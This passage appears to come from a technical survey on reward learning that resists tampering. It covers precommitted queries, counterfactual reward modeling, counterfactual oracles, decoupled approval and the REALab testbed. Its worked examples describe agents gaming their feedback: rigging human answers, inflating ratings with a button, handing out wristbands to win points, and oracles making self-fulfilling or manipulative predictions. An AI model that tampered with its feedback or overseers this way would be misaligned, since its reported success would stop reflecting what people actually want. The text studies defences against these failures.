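Schlaginhaufen and colleagues avoid this search by drawing random reward functions and training a policy for each. Their main algorithm also assumes known features and the logistic model. It repeats these steps:

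1. Draw a reward function at random from a Gaussian distribution centred on the current estimate $\hat\theta$. The distribution is wider in directions that earlier comparisons have covered less.
2. Train a policy to maximize the drawn reward.
3. Run this policy once, run a reference policy that maximizes $\hat\theta$ itself, and add the pair of trajectories to a pool without asking anyone about it.
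4. Once the pool is varied enough to multiply the determinant by $1 + C$, select queries from it by the D-optimal criterion. The selection is greedy and can repeat a pair. It stops when the determinant reaches the value that asking about every pair once would give, or when it has chosen as many queries as there are pairs in the pool.
5. Have people answer the selected queries, update $\hat\theta$ and the reference policy, and start a new pool.

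The guarantee concerns regret, which is the total true reward lost during training compared with always following the best policy, averaged over the two policies run in each round. After $T$ rounds, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the regret is at most

$$O\!\left(\sqrt{(1+C)\,\kappa\, d^3\, T \log^3(dT/\delta)}\right)$$

Here $d$ and $\delta$ have the same meaning as before, and $\kappa$ is again the largest value of $1/(p(1-p))$. The regret grows only with the square root of $T$, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. A larger $C$ means fewer, larger batches of questions but somewhat more regret. The number of batches grows only logarithmically with $T$, so people rarely have to wait for the system. The queries within a batch are precommitted, so a corrupted answer can affect only later batches.

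The D-optimal selector ignores the rewards, but the optimizer supplies its candidates. In every pair, one trajectory comes from a policy trained to maximize the current reward estimate, and the other from a policy trained on a random variation of that estimate. People therefore mostly see behaviour that scores highly under the current estimate or one close to it. The optimizer also affects when people are asked, because if both policies kept producing the same trajectory, the determinant would never grow and no question would be triggered.

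This lets the optimizer influence the questions but doesn't necessarily give it an incentive to do so. Each policy maximizes a reward over its own trajectory, and later answers don't change that reward. In this respect the policies resemble the current-reward agent that Everitt and colleagues describe. The protection would disappear if the designer replaced them with a single agent that planned across rounds to maximize whatever reward it later learned.

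A simpler version of the algorithm removes most of the connection. It compares each new policy's trajectory with one from the previous policy, without building up a pool, and centres the random rewards on zero instead of on $\hat\theta$. The width of the distribution depends on the number of rounds and which pairs have already been compared, but not on people's answers. The answers therefore don't affect any question, and a designer could collect all the trajectories first and ask people about them at the end, as in REGIME. The same training method still produces the behaviour, but it uses random rewards that aren't learned from people's answers.

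Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that this version finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best after about $\kappa d^3/\epsilon^2$ rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. The corresponding part of REGIME's bound is $\kappa^2 d^2/\epsilon^2$, so random exploration scales better when $\kappa$ is larger than $d$, the number of features.

Both versions were tested on a simulated task in which a cart has to balance a pole, with preferences generated from the task's true reward. Over 30 rounds, all the variants performed about as well as an agent trained directly on that reward. The variants without D-optimal selection used at most 150 comparisons, and those with it needed significantly fewer. The task is simple and the simulated judge cannot be persuaded, so the experiment measures how efficient the questions are but doesn't test whether an optimizer could rig the answers. With the random rewards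 centred on zero, the final policy was still good, but the policies performed poorly throughout training because most maximized rewards that had nothing to do with balancing the pole.

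## Learning from the answers that would have been given under a default policy

A precommitted schedule stops the optimizer from changing the questions, but the optimizer can still influence how people answer them. A child who cannot choose which parent to ask can still influence the answer by leaving banking brochures on the kitchen table. To avoid this problem, Armstrong and colleagues have the designer pick a *default policy*, a reference way of acting, and define the reward function as the one the agent would have learned by following that policy. The agent never has to actually follow it.

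### The reward in the envelope

Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent whose reward function is written on a piece of paper in an envelope. If someone wrote it an hour ago, the agent can only try to find out what it is. If someone will write it an hour from now, the agent can first write whatever reward function is easiest to satisfy. In a third version, the agent is told to maximize the reward function that someone would have written in an hour's time if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still write its own note, but it would learn nothing from that note about what the person would have written.

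The same construction works for any learning process $\rho$, however easy it is to rig. Let $\pi_0$ be the default policy. In an environment $\mu$, following $\pi_0$ would produce each complete history $h'$ with some probability, and $\rho$ would turn that history into a reward function. Averaging over these imagined histories gives

$$P(R \mid \eta_{\pi_0}, \mu) = \sum_{h'} P(h' \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(R \mid h', \rho)$$

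The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, so it weights the results by its beliefs after its real history $h_n$:

$$P(R \mid h_n, \rho_{\pi_0}) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \eta_{\pi_0}, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi)$$

This second formula is the definition of an uninfluenceable process, with $\eta_{\pi_0}$ connecting environments to reward functions. The agent's real policy does not appear in the first formula, so its actions cannot change the reward function that belongs to an environment. They can only give the agent evidence about which environment it is in.

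If the child's default policy is to ask its mother, the reward function is $R_B$ in $\mu_{BB}$ and $\mu_{BD}$, and $R_D$ in the other two environments. The child's original rule did not assign a single reward function to $\mu_{BD}$, where the parents disagree, but under the default policy the mother's answer counts. The child may still talk to its father, but his answer is now only evidence of what the mother would say. If the parents agree 80% of the time and each career is equally likely, the child's expected reward function after hearing "banker" from the father is $0.8R_B + 0.2R_D$ instead of $R_B$. The child gains nothing from the brochures, because the mother would not have seen them under the default policy.

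The real conversation no longer has to satisfy the four conditions for an uninfluenceable process. The child can choose whom to ask, influence the answers, or ask nobody, because its reward depends on an imagined conversation in which the optimizer takes no part.

### The grid experiments

Armstrong and colleagues tested this idea on the grid with the two parents, the money and the stethoscope. The agent starts one step from the money, one from the stethoscope, one from the father and two from the mother. The default policy walks to the mother and then into a wall, which ends the episode, so the counterfactual agent's reward function is whichever one the mother would name. The standard agent adopts the answer of the first parent it reaches. Both agents used Q-learning, with 1,000 runs for each setup.

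| What the parents would say | Standard agent's best plan | Value the standard agent expects | Its value by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's best plan | Counterfactual agent's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | Take the money | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | Take the stethoscope | 0.9 |
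| Independent answers, each equally likely | Ask the father and obey | 5.2 | 2.45 | Ask the mother and obey | 5.0 |
| The same answer, "banker" or "doctor" with equal probability | Ask the father and obey | 5.2 | 5.2 | Ask the father and obey | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent walks over to hear an answer it already knows, because only hearing it gives the agent $R_B$. The detour lowers reward by 0.4 under both reward functions, so the agent is sacrificing reward with certainty. The counterfactual agent skips the question.

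In the second row, the standard agent avoids asking to keep its 50–50 mixture. Avoiding the question does not help the counterfactual agent, because the mother would have said "doctor" whether or not the agent actually asks.

In the third row, the standard agent picks the more convenient parent, the father, because asking him takes three steps in all and asking the mother takes five. If the mother's answer is the right one, the father's advice is wrong half the time, and the agent then gets −0.3. The average is $\tfrac14(9.7) + \tfrac14(0.7) + \tfrac12(-0.3) = 2.45$. In the last row, the counterfactual agent also asks the father, because his answer reveals the mother's and the agent can learn from its default policy without following it.

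The comparison depends on the experimenters' decision to define the mother's answer as correct. If they had chosen the father's answer but left the default policy unchanged, the standard agent would have scored 5.2 in the third row and the counterfactual agent only 2.25. The experiment therefore shows that the counterfactual agent pursues the target its designer gave it, but does not show whether that target is a good one.

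The third row also shows that the agent may have little reason to ask. Taking the money without any advice would be worth 4.9 to the counterfactual agent, only 0.1 less than consulting the mother. If she stood one square farther away, the trip would take two more steps and the agent would not ask her. An uninfluenceable agent asks only when the answer is worth the effort, and here it loses little by not knowing the answer because banking has the larger reward.

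Both agents started with the correct probabilities for each parent's answers, and the update rule needed only three possible beliefs: banker, doctor or an even mixture. The experiment therefore avoids the hardest part of the method, working out what people would have said.

### Counterfactual reward modeling, step by step

Everitt and colleagues turn the idea into a planning algorithm that has to make this prediction. The algorithm, counterfactual reward modeling, needs three things from the designer: a causal model of the world and of how people give feedback, a simple reward model that takes feedback at face value, and a default policy known to be safe. They suggest training the default policy in a sandboxed simulation until it is reasonably competent, but not beyond human level. The agent then evaluates each possible plan in five steps:

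1. Predict the states that the plan would lead to and the feedback the user would give along the way.
2. Use Bayes' rule to estimate the user's hidden values from all of this feedback, together with the feedback already received.
3. Go back to the initial state, keep the estimated values, and predict the feedback the user would have given if the agent had followed the default policy.
4. Give this imagined feedback to the reward model, which produces a reward function.
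5. Use that reward function to score the states from step 1.

The agent chooses the plan with the highest score. Steps 2 and 3 follow a standard method for counterfactuals, described in *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025). The predictor infers the hidden factors behind what it observed, changes the action, and predicts the new result with those factors held fixed.

The score evaluates the states the agent's real plan produces, using the feedback the agent would have received under the default policy. A plan can therefore raise its score by producing better states, but not by producing more favorable feedback. The real feedback affects the score only by improving the agent's later decisions, so the agent's only incentive regarding that feedback is to make it more informative.

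On the grid with rocks, diamonds, an expert and a fool, the default policy walks around only the left half, where the expert is. An agent that has explored the whole grid knows what the expert and the fool each say, so it can predict that the default policy would have met the expert. It uses the expert's values to score every plan, so visiting the fool again cannot make unwanted rocks valuable.

Unlike the current-reward agent, the counterfactual agent has a reason to look for the expert, whose answers are worth an average of half a point per object. It will make the trip if it expects to gain more reward from the answers than it loses by walking. For the same reason, it has an incentive to keep the user able to give feedback, and to avoid irreversible plans that later feedback might show to be mistakes.

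### How much depends on a correct likelihood

Direct Bayesian inference would stop after step 2 and maximize reward according to the estimated values. Both methods need the designer to specify a *likelihood*, the probability of each piece of feedback given each possible set of values. Direct inference uses the hidden values both to explain the feedback and to calculate the reward, and the two uses must match.

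Suppose a programmer accidentally reverses the meaning of the hidden value for rocks, so that +1 stands for a user who dislikes them. The likelihood correctly reflects this reversal, with the expert reporting −1 when the hidden value is +1. An agent that uses direct inference receives −1, deduces a value of +1 and collects rocks. The counterfactual agent also deduces +1, but uses it only to predict that the expert would have said −1 to the default policy. The reward model interprets this −1 literally and penalizes rocks. Because the hidden value is only an intermediate step, relabelling it doesn't change the resulting reward.

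A false assumption about a source is harder to overcome. If the designer treats the fool as a second expert and the agent has met only the fool, direct inference leads to the conclusion that the user wants everything. The counterfactual agent makes the same mistake in step 2, so it predicts that the expert would have agreed with the fool and gets the same wrong reward function. Everitt and colleagues therefore claim only that the counterfactual method *may* be less sensitive to some errors in the likelihood. The reward model's task is easier because the imagined feedback comes from a safe policy, but the agent still has to interpret real feedback that it may have corrupted.

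They expect the computation to be about as demanding as full Bayesian inference. Alternatively, the designer can occasionally make the counterfactual happen and learn from those cases.

### The counterfactual oracle

This approach comes from work on *oracles*, AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle that predicts a company's profit can affect the profit, because investors read the prediction. If the oracle's reward depends on accuracy, it has a reason to choose self-fulfilling predictions, or even answers that manipulate its readers into giving it more power.

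Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a lottery. After the oracle answers, a random device usually ends the episode with no reward, and only then do people read the answer. With some small probability, the device instead hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system waits to see what happens and scores the hidden answer. If $E$ is the event that nobody reads the answer, $I_E$ is 1 when $E$ happens and 0 otherwise, $F$ is the quantity in question and $o$ is the oracle's answer, the reward is

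$$I_E \cdot S(F, o)$$

Here $S$ is a *proper scoring rule*, a formula such as $-(F-o)^2$ whose expected value is highest when the answer is the true expectation. The oracle maximizes its expected reward by reporting $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E)$, the expected value of $F$ if nobody reads its answer. The answer can't influence this quantity, and the oracle gets no reward for persuading a reader. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design with two copies of the world, one with readers and one without. The reward depends only on the copy without readers, so no path leads from a published answer to the reward.

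Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If no prediction is published, the companies earn 25, 24 and so on down to 0. Publishing a prediction changes a company's profit to 70% of its original profit plus 60% of the prediction. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earns 7.8 if the published prediction is 6. The network's error fell to zero on unpublished predictions, but not on published ones. Once the network has learned the original profits perfectly, each published prediction is too low by 30% of the original profit, which gives an average squared error of about 19.

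An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its *published* predictions would instead predict 10.5 for the company that would have earned 6, since $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 10.5 = 10.5$. That prediction is perfectly accurate, but only because the oracle has raised the company's profit by 75%. The counterfactual oracle gives up accuracy about the real world to remove the incentive to influence outcomes in this way.

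### The price of withholding answers

The oracle learns only from hidden answers. If the device hides 1% of answers, each training label takes 100 episodes on average, with a 37% chance of still having no label after 100 episodes and a 5% chance after 300. Armstrong and O'Rourke's learning curves omit this delay because they count only the episodes with hidden answers. At 1%, 500 training episodes would require about 50,000 episodes in total.

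Hiding 10% of the answers would reduce the average wait to 10 episodes, but people would lose one answer in ten. Asking several questions per episode also produces more labels. With 20 questions per episode and a 1% chance of hiding all their answers, the oracle gets an average of one label every five episodes, although the labels arrive in groups of 20 and each group describes a single situation.

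A reward learner could use a similar lottery by following its default policy in a random 1% of episodes and training its reward model only on people's answers in those episodes. Christiano and colleagues' system needed 700 comparisons for its simulated robots. At one comparison per default episode, that would take about 70,000 episodes in total. The learner would not have to predict any counterfactual answers, but the default policy would have to be safe to run. People would also remember the other 99% of episodes, so an optimizer that planned across episodes could still influence their answers.

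The lottery works only if people respond to a hidden answer by carrying on without it. If they ask a second oracle the same question, the first oracle's best answer predicts what happens after people read the second oracle's answer. Scoring some answers also requires costly action, such as giving a medical treatment without seeing the prediction of whether it will work.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a version without a lottery, in which the oracle plans in an imagined world where people always see a blank screen. People still see every real answer, but the oracle needs a model of how they would respond to the blank screen, and a second oracle causes the same difficulty.

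### Which default policy?

What the agent values depends on the default policy, and a poor choice of policy can make the learned reward useless even though it remains uninfluenceable. The table shows the reward function for each environment under four default policies for the child. If the child asks nobody, its rule keeps each career at 50%, as on the grid.

| Environment | Ask the mother | Ask the father | Toss a fair coin to choose a parent | Ask nobody |
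|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\mu_{BB}$ | $R_B$ | $R_B$ | $R_B$ | $(R_B+R_D)/2$ |
| $\mu_{BD}$ | $R_B$ | $R_D$ | $(R_B+R_D)/2$ | $(R_B+R_D)/2$ |
| $\mu_{DB}$ | $R_D$ | $R_B$ | $(R_B+R_D)/2$ | $(R_B+R_D)/2$ |
| $\mu_{DD}$ | $R_D$ | $R_D$ | $R_D$ | $(R_B+R_D)/2$ |

Doing nothing is the worst default policy here, although it sounds like the safest. Under it, no answer from either parent could change the child's reward function, so the child would always choose the money. In the envelope example, doing nothing works because someone writes the note without being asked. When people answer only if the agent asks, the default policy has to include asking.

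The default policy also determines whom the agent trusts, just as a fixed rule for choosing questions does. If the agent would have met only the fool under the default policy, it would deliver every object it could find, even after hearing the truth from the expert. Counterfactual learning makes the choice of authority part of the default policy, so people can inspect it in advance, but they still have to choose well.

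A default policy does not have to be a good way to behave. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, imagine a robot that gives wristbands to adults at the door of a concert and later works at the bar. It gets a point for serving someone with a wristband and loses a point for serving someone without one. It also loses a point for asking to see an ID, or if a human check finds that it has made a mistake. Humans check only 1% of the people whose ID the robot hasn't checked. The robot therefore gives everyone a wristband, because an almost certain extra point at the bar outweighs the small risk of a penalty.

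The solution is to reward the robot for serving people who *would* have a wristband if it had checked every ID. Only adults would, so handing out extra wristbands no longer helps. The robot gives wristbands and drinks to exactly the people it believes are adults. Following the default policy would lose it an average of one point per person, because each check deducts a point and the policy then serves drinks at random. The robot doesn't have to follow that policy, so a designer can choose one that asks thorough questions even if they would be too slow or annoying to ask in practice. However, if the default policy never runs, nobody can check its predicted results.

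### Answers that nobody can check

Even if the default policy runs sometimes, we cannot learn from those runs what would have happened under that policy in an episode where the agent did something else. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) explains that we can observe only one of the possible outcomes in each case, and that in general neither observations nor experiments are enough to determine the others.

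In the parents example, suppose thousands of children each ask one parent, chosen at random. Asking the other parent as well would not help, because the first conversation would change the second answer. Half the mothers and half the fathers say "banker", and the rest say "doctor". These results are consistent with parents who always agree, answer independently or always disagree. If a particular father said "doctor", the probability that the mother would have said "banker" is 0, 1/2 or 1 respectively, and studying more families would not show which is correct.

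Data can sometimes narrow the range. If 90% of mothers and 90% of fathers say "doctor", both parents must say "doctor" in at least 80% of couples. A child who hears "doctor" from the father can then be at least about 89% sure that the mother would have said the same. The designer could make the agent plan for the whole range instead of relying on a single guess, though a wide range may give it little guidance.

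Random withholding partly answers this objection, because it provides real observations of people who haven't read the oracle's prediction. These observations can establish an average for similar cases, but not what one particular person would have said, which counterfactual reward modeling tries to predict from that person's other feedback. Researchers can check such predictions directly in synthetic data, as *Counterfactual reasoning* does with language models, because they know the rule that generates both outcomes, which they don't for real people.

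### When the causal model is wrong

The uninfluenceability guarantee concerns the agent's own beliefs, so it can hold even if those beliefs are false. In the paper on the concert robot, Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows the true model of the world. They add that if the agent's model is wrong, the designer must still use that model to define the counterfactual.

This keeps the incentives consistent but doesn't make the predictions correct. Suppose the child's model leaves out the effect of brochures. The child happens to leave some on the table, and the mother says "banker". The child takes her answer as evidence of what she would have said anyway and confidently adopts the wrong reward function.

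If the child plans with the faulty model, it sees no benefit in leaving more brochures, because the model predicts they will have no effect. But a child that learns by trial and error can discover that leaving brochures is usually followed by a belief in $R_B$, and that this belief leads to high rewards. It would then leave them on purpose, even though its formula for the reward still describes an uninfluenceable process. Armstrong and colleagues' agents also learned by trial and error, but their update rules did not contain this mistake.

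Everitt and colleagues propose two precautions. One is to have the agent plan as if its reward model and its counterfactual predictions will never change, so that it doesn't resist when people correct either one. The other is to combine several agents, including a counterfactual agent, a direct Bayesian one and a current-reward one, and let them vote on plans or veto each other's. Voting would help most if the agents made different mistakes. For example, a faulty likelihood shared by the counterfactual and Bayesian agents would mislead both.

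### Answers that go stale

The default history starts at the same point as the real one but diverges from it as the agent acts. After a year, the people in the imagined history have seen none of the agent's work and know nothing of the problems it has caused or solved. Their answers still reflect any change of mind that would have happened without the agent, but not anything people learned *because* of the agent, including good reasons to want something different.

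A designer could restart the default policy from today's situation instead of the original one. This would update the imagined answers, but the agent's earlier actions could then affect them. An agent that knew the restart was coming would have a reason to influence people's answers before it happened.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, makes a related criticism of counterfactual oracles. These oracles predict what would happen if nobody read their answer, so the prediction can be wrong once someone reads it if the outcome depends on what that person believes. An oracle could instead give a prediction that stays true after people read it, but there is often more than one. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and any of 10%, 80% or 90% would be correct if the oracle announced it. The oracle would therefore determine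 her chance of success by choosing which figure to announce.

Heitzig's solution is for the oracle to report a set of values by a fixed rule. It must report the smallest set that contains exactly the probabilities that can result when a reader acts on any part of the set. In simple cases, this set is a range from the outcome with no prediction to the value approached by repeatedly announcing the latest outcome. For the company that would have earned 6, announcing 6 leads to 7.8, announcing 7.8 leads to 8.88, and the sequence approaches 10.5. The oracle would report a range from 6 to 10.5, provided that announcing a range has no more extreme effect than announcing the values in it. The counterfactual oracle reports the bottom of this range, and an oracle rewarded for accurate published predictions reports the top.

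The criticism is less damaging when the goal is to learn a reward. A profit forecast is supposed to match the real profit, but a reward function is a standard for judging what the agent does, and people can reasonably set that standard in a world the agent hasn't influenced. However, this excludes the agent's effects on people's views, including some they would welcome.

The organization LawZero is applying counterfactual questions to the Scientist AI, a system that predicts events without pursuing goals of its own. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes training questions about how likely an event would be if the system gave a particular answer, repeated for different answers. Unlike the blank-screen question, these take the answer's effect into account. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating such counterfactuals accurately is still an open problem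 and that work on the system is under way.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal argument for this design. The predictor learns from a fixed dataset, and the consequences of its published answers never affect its training. If several predictions would each come true once published, separate code chooses among them by written criteria that people can audit. Under the paper's assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that coordinates many false answers to cause harm. The guarantee doesn't cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, or a dataset designed to steer the results. Such a predictor could perform step 3 of counterfactual reward modeling with no incentive to favor a particular answer, but only if it can evaluate the counterfactuals accurately.

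### Changing the process while it runs

An agent that learns from a default history can be hard to redirect. Suppose a guard at the concert takes a wristband away from an adult who is already drunk. The robot will still serve that person, because its reward depends on who would have had a wristband if it had checked every ID. The guard's decision is not part of that imagined history. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that the method is unsuitable when people want their actual decisions to control the agent.

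Everitt and colleagues' version is more flexible about the user's values because the agent can use new feedback to improve its estimate of them, and therefore its prediction of what the user would have said under the default policy. But the default policy, the reward model and the rule for interpreting feedback stay fixed. A designer could let people revise these too and count only the revisions they would have made under the default policy. That would keep the process uninfluenceable, but it would exclude corrections to problems that appear only when the optimizer is acting, which are often the corrections people most need to make.

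For cases where real decisions have to count, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a different method, the *causal counterfactual*. The robot gains a point for serving an adult and loses one for serving a minor, but only if a human has checked that person's ID. The robot cannot influence what the check reveals, so it again gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are adults. This method needs no imagined history, and the result depends on what a real person finds. Its drawback is similar to that of the counterfactual oracle. If humans check 1% of customers, the robot gets no feedback on whether it was right to serve 99 out of 100 drinks.

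## Asking about actions the agent did not take

Counterfactual oracles learn nothing from the answers that people read. A less wasteful approach is to let the optimizer act as usual but ask people for *decoupled feedback*, which is feedback about a state or action other than the one the agent visited or took. If an action distorts the feedback, the distortion then affects what people say about that other state or action.

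### Checking a reward from somewhere else

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, imagine a house robot that finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. An ordinary agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so all of the robot's evidence about the shower comes from the faulty sensor. If $\dot R(s)$ is the true reward of state $s$, the robot observes

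$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

where $C_s$ is the distortion that occurs in that state.

If rewards can be distorted in any way, no agent can be sure of doing well. Every true reward function $\dot R$ with values between 0 and 1 has an opposite, $1 - \dot R$, and some distortion makes the two look identical to the agent. A policy that does well under one does badly under the other. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues prove that every policy's worst-case loss is at least half the largest loss any policy could suffer. They also show that an agent can fail almost completely even if it treats rewards only as evidence and knows that a few of them are false.

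Decoupled feedback gives the agent independent evidence about the same state. In each state, the agent receives a report about a randomly chosen state, which may be a different one. Suppose the robot knows that at most one of two rooms, the kitchen and the shower, distorts the reports it hears there. If it hears the same report about the shower in both rooms, the report must be correct, because a false report in both would require both rooms to distort what it hears. An ordinary robot can't make this comparison because it can assess each room only from inside it.

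More generally, suppose at most $q$ states distort the reports. The agent can learn a state's true reward if it can get reports about that state from more than $2q$ states, because the correct reports outnumber the false ones. Reports from a single state that the designer knows to be safe, such as the laboratory, are also enough. The theorem assumes that the agent can travel between all states. An agent that moves at random then learns the whole reward function in finite expected time.

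This works for faulty sensors because the fault depends on where the robot is. It doesn't correct a person who is wrong about showers, since that person would give the same wrong answer in every room.

### Drawing the action and the query separately

Reports about random states may have little to do with what the agent is currently learning. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents a method called decoupled approval, in which the query still concerns the agent's current state and only the action in the query is changed.

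The feedback is a number, called approval, that expresses how much a supervisor would like the agent to take a given action. The supervisor is supposed to consider long-term consequences, so the optimizer only has to choose the action with the highest approval at each step, without adding up future approval.

Let $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ be the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. The policy-gradient version of the algorithm repeats four steps:

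1. Draw an action $a$ and a query $k$ independently from $\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)$.
2. Carry out $a$, which leads to a new state $s'$.
3. Ask the supervisor to rate $k$. The true rating is $\delta(s,k)$, but the agent receives a possibly corrupted rating $\tilde d$.
4. Update the policy by $\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \tilde d\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$, where $\alpha$ sets the size of the update.

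The gradient in the last step is the change in the parameters that makes $k$ more likely, so a higher rating reinforces $k$ more strongly. The executed action $a$ is not reinforced. Setting $k = a$ would give the ordinary algorithm, in which people rate whatever the agent has just done.

Decoupled approval chooses the query separately from the action the agent takes, but it still draws both from the policy. An action that the policy takes once in a thousand steps comes up in about one query in a thousand, and an action that it never takes never comes up. The policy's earlier actions also determine which state the next query is about. If people overrate an action, it becomes more common in both the queries and the agent's behaviour.

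A simpler safeguard would have the agent propose each action and wait for a rating before carrying it out. The action then could not affect its own rating, but the supervisor would have to answer before every step. Drawing the query separately lets the supervisor answer later. In a forum post announcing the work, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues describe the method as closely related to counterfactual oracles.

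### Why a shared distortion cancels

The main guarantee assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the rating of every query. The amount may depend on the new state $s'$, and therefore on what the agent did, but it can't depend on what the supervisor was asked:

$$\tilde d = \delta(s,k) + c_{s'}$$

The expected policy update, leaving out $\alpha$, then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[c_{s'}\big]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]$$

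The second part is a product of two averages because the action and the query are independent once the state and the policy are fixed. The last average is zero:

$$\sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \sum_k \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The probabilities of all the queries add up to 1, so raising some must lower others, and a bonus shared by every query can't favour any of them. Only the first part remains, which is the update the agent would expect from uncorrupted ratings. The two averages don't separate in the ordinary algorithm, because the agent reinforces the same action that caused the corruption.

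This works even if the supervisor doesn't recognize tampering and the agent has no model of how the corruption arises. But the guarantee covers only the average direction of learning. The agent can still corrupt its feedback, so the process does not meet the conditions for being uninfluenceable.

### A button that raises every rating

Suppose an agent can work, which earns an approval of 1, or press a button, which earns 0 but adds 10 to any feedback the agent receives at that step. Let $p$ be the probability that it presses the button. The table shows the average rating that the agent observes for each action. The last column assumes that the button raises only ratings of button-pressing.

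| | Ordinary learning | Decoupled, button raises all ratings | Decoupled, button raises only its own rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | $1 + 10p$ | 1 |
| Press the button | 10 | $10p$ | $10p$ |
| Advantage of working | −9 | 1 | $1 - 10p$ |

An ordinary learner gets a rating of 10 whenever it presses the button, so it learns to press it. Under decoupled approval, pressing the button raises the ratings of both queries equally often, so working keeps its true advantage of 1 for any value of $p$. If the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of pressing the button, the average update is $-p(1-p)$ for the decoupled learner and $+9p(1-p)$ for the ordinary one.

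Uesato and colleagues ran a version of this example 100 times from random starting points. Decoupled policy gradients favoured working on more than 80% of steps in 95 of the runs, while the ordinary version did so in none. They also randomly generated 1,000 environments, each with ten states and four actions, and gave each state its own corruption. The decoupled agent achieved at least 80% of the approver's return in all of them, and the ordinary approval agent did so in 35%. These environments satisfy the assumption about corruption by design, so they test the algorithm but not how realistic the assumption is.

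### Why Q-learning needs a correction

Drawing the query separately is not enough to protect Q-learning, because it usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, so its policy changes as the estimates do. Whether that action is pressing the button or working, the agent mostly takes it and mostly asks about it. Questions about the button therefore tend to arrive when the agent is pressing it and ratings are inflated, even though the questions do not cause the inflation.

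For example, suppose the agent chooses its favourite action 90% of the time, both when acting and when asking. It favours the button for 100 steps, then working for the next 100.

| | Questions about the button | Average rating | Questions about working | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| While it favours the button | 90 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| While it favours working | 10 | 1 | 90 | 2 |
| All 200 steps | 100 | 8.2 | 100 | 2.8 |

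Working has the higher average in each period, but the button has the higher average overall. This is *confounding*, in which a common cause, here the changing policy, makes two things rise and fall together.

The remedy is an *importance-sampling correction*, which gives each answer a weight inversely proportional to the probability of asking the question. Each period then counts equally for both actions. The averages become 5 for the button and 6 for working, which restores the true difference of 1. In the algorithm itself, the correction changes the learning rate to

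$$\alpha = \frac{\alpha_{\text{init}}}{M(s)\,\pi_K(k \mid s)}$$

where $\alpha_{\text{init}}$ is a constant, $M(s)$ counts visits to the state and $\pi_K(k \mid s)$ is the probability of the query. With this change, Uesato and colleagues prove that the differences between the learned values converge to the differences between the true approvals, under the same assumption about corruption. Policy gradients need no separate correction because $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$ already divides by the query's probability.

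Of the 100 test runs, decoupled Q-learning favoured working on more than 80% of steps in 98 with the correction and in 15 without it. Ordinary approval Q-learning never did. Even without the correction, decoupling usually worked if the agent was initially unlikely to press the button, because it then had few chances to associate the button with high ratings.

### Actions that raise only their own ratings

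The guarantee fails if pressing the button raises only the ratings of button-pressing. The agent then sees an inflated rating only when it presses the button and asks about pressing it at the same step, so pressing has an average rating of $10p$, where $p$ is the probability that the agent presses the button. Working is always rated 1, so pressing has the higher average rating once the agent does it more than 10% of the time.

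Above 10%, each update tends to make pressing more common, which raises the button's rating further, while below 10% updates tend to make pressing rarer. A learner that starts out pressing the button half the time will probably end up pressing it all the time, while one that starts at 5% will probably learn to work. Decoupling still helps, because an ordinary learner would favour the button from any starting point, but the result depends on how often the agent presses the button at the start.

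The threshold is the true advantage of working divided by the size of the bonus. A bonus of 1,000 lowers it to 0.1%, which an agent could easily exceed through routine exploration. Lasting effects lower the threshold too. If each press inflated the button's ratings for 100 steps, a bonus of only 10 would lower the threshold to about 0.1%, because pressing at that rate would affect about a tenth of the answers.

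Uesato and colleagues call these actions *self-aggrandizing* and acknowledge that their assumption about corruption is too strong for many real settings. They suggest that the guarantee might still hold if such actions are rare enough, but leave the proof to future work. Persuasion is probably a common example. The child's banking brochures improve its mother's opinion of banking more than her opinion of other careers. An assistant that gets its user hooked on a game could likewise raise the user's ratings of game suggestions without improving their opinion of anything else it does.

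### Feedback stored in movable blocks

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated three-dimensional world for testing whether agents tamper with their feedback. Most simulators send the reward through a channel the agent can't touch. In REALab, as in the tampering test by Rahtz and colleagues, the distance between two blocks stores the feedback, and the agent can push, carry or throw either block. Moving one block changes the reading only until the next update, while moving the other changes all later readings too. The blocks represent the people or instruments that provide feedback in a real application.

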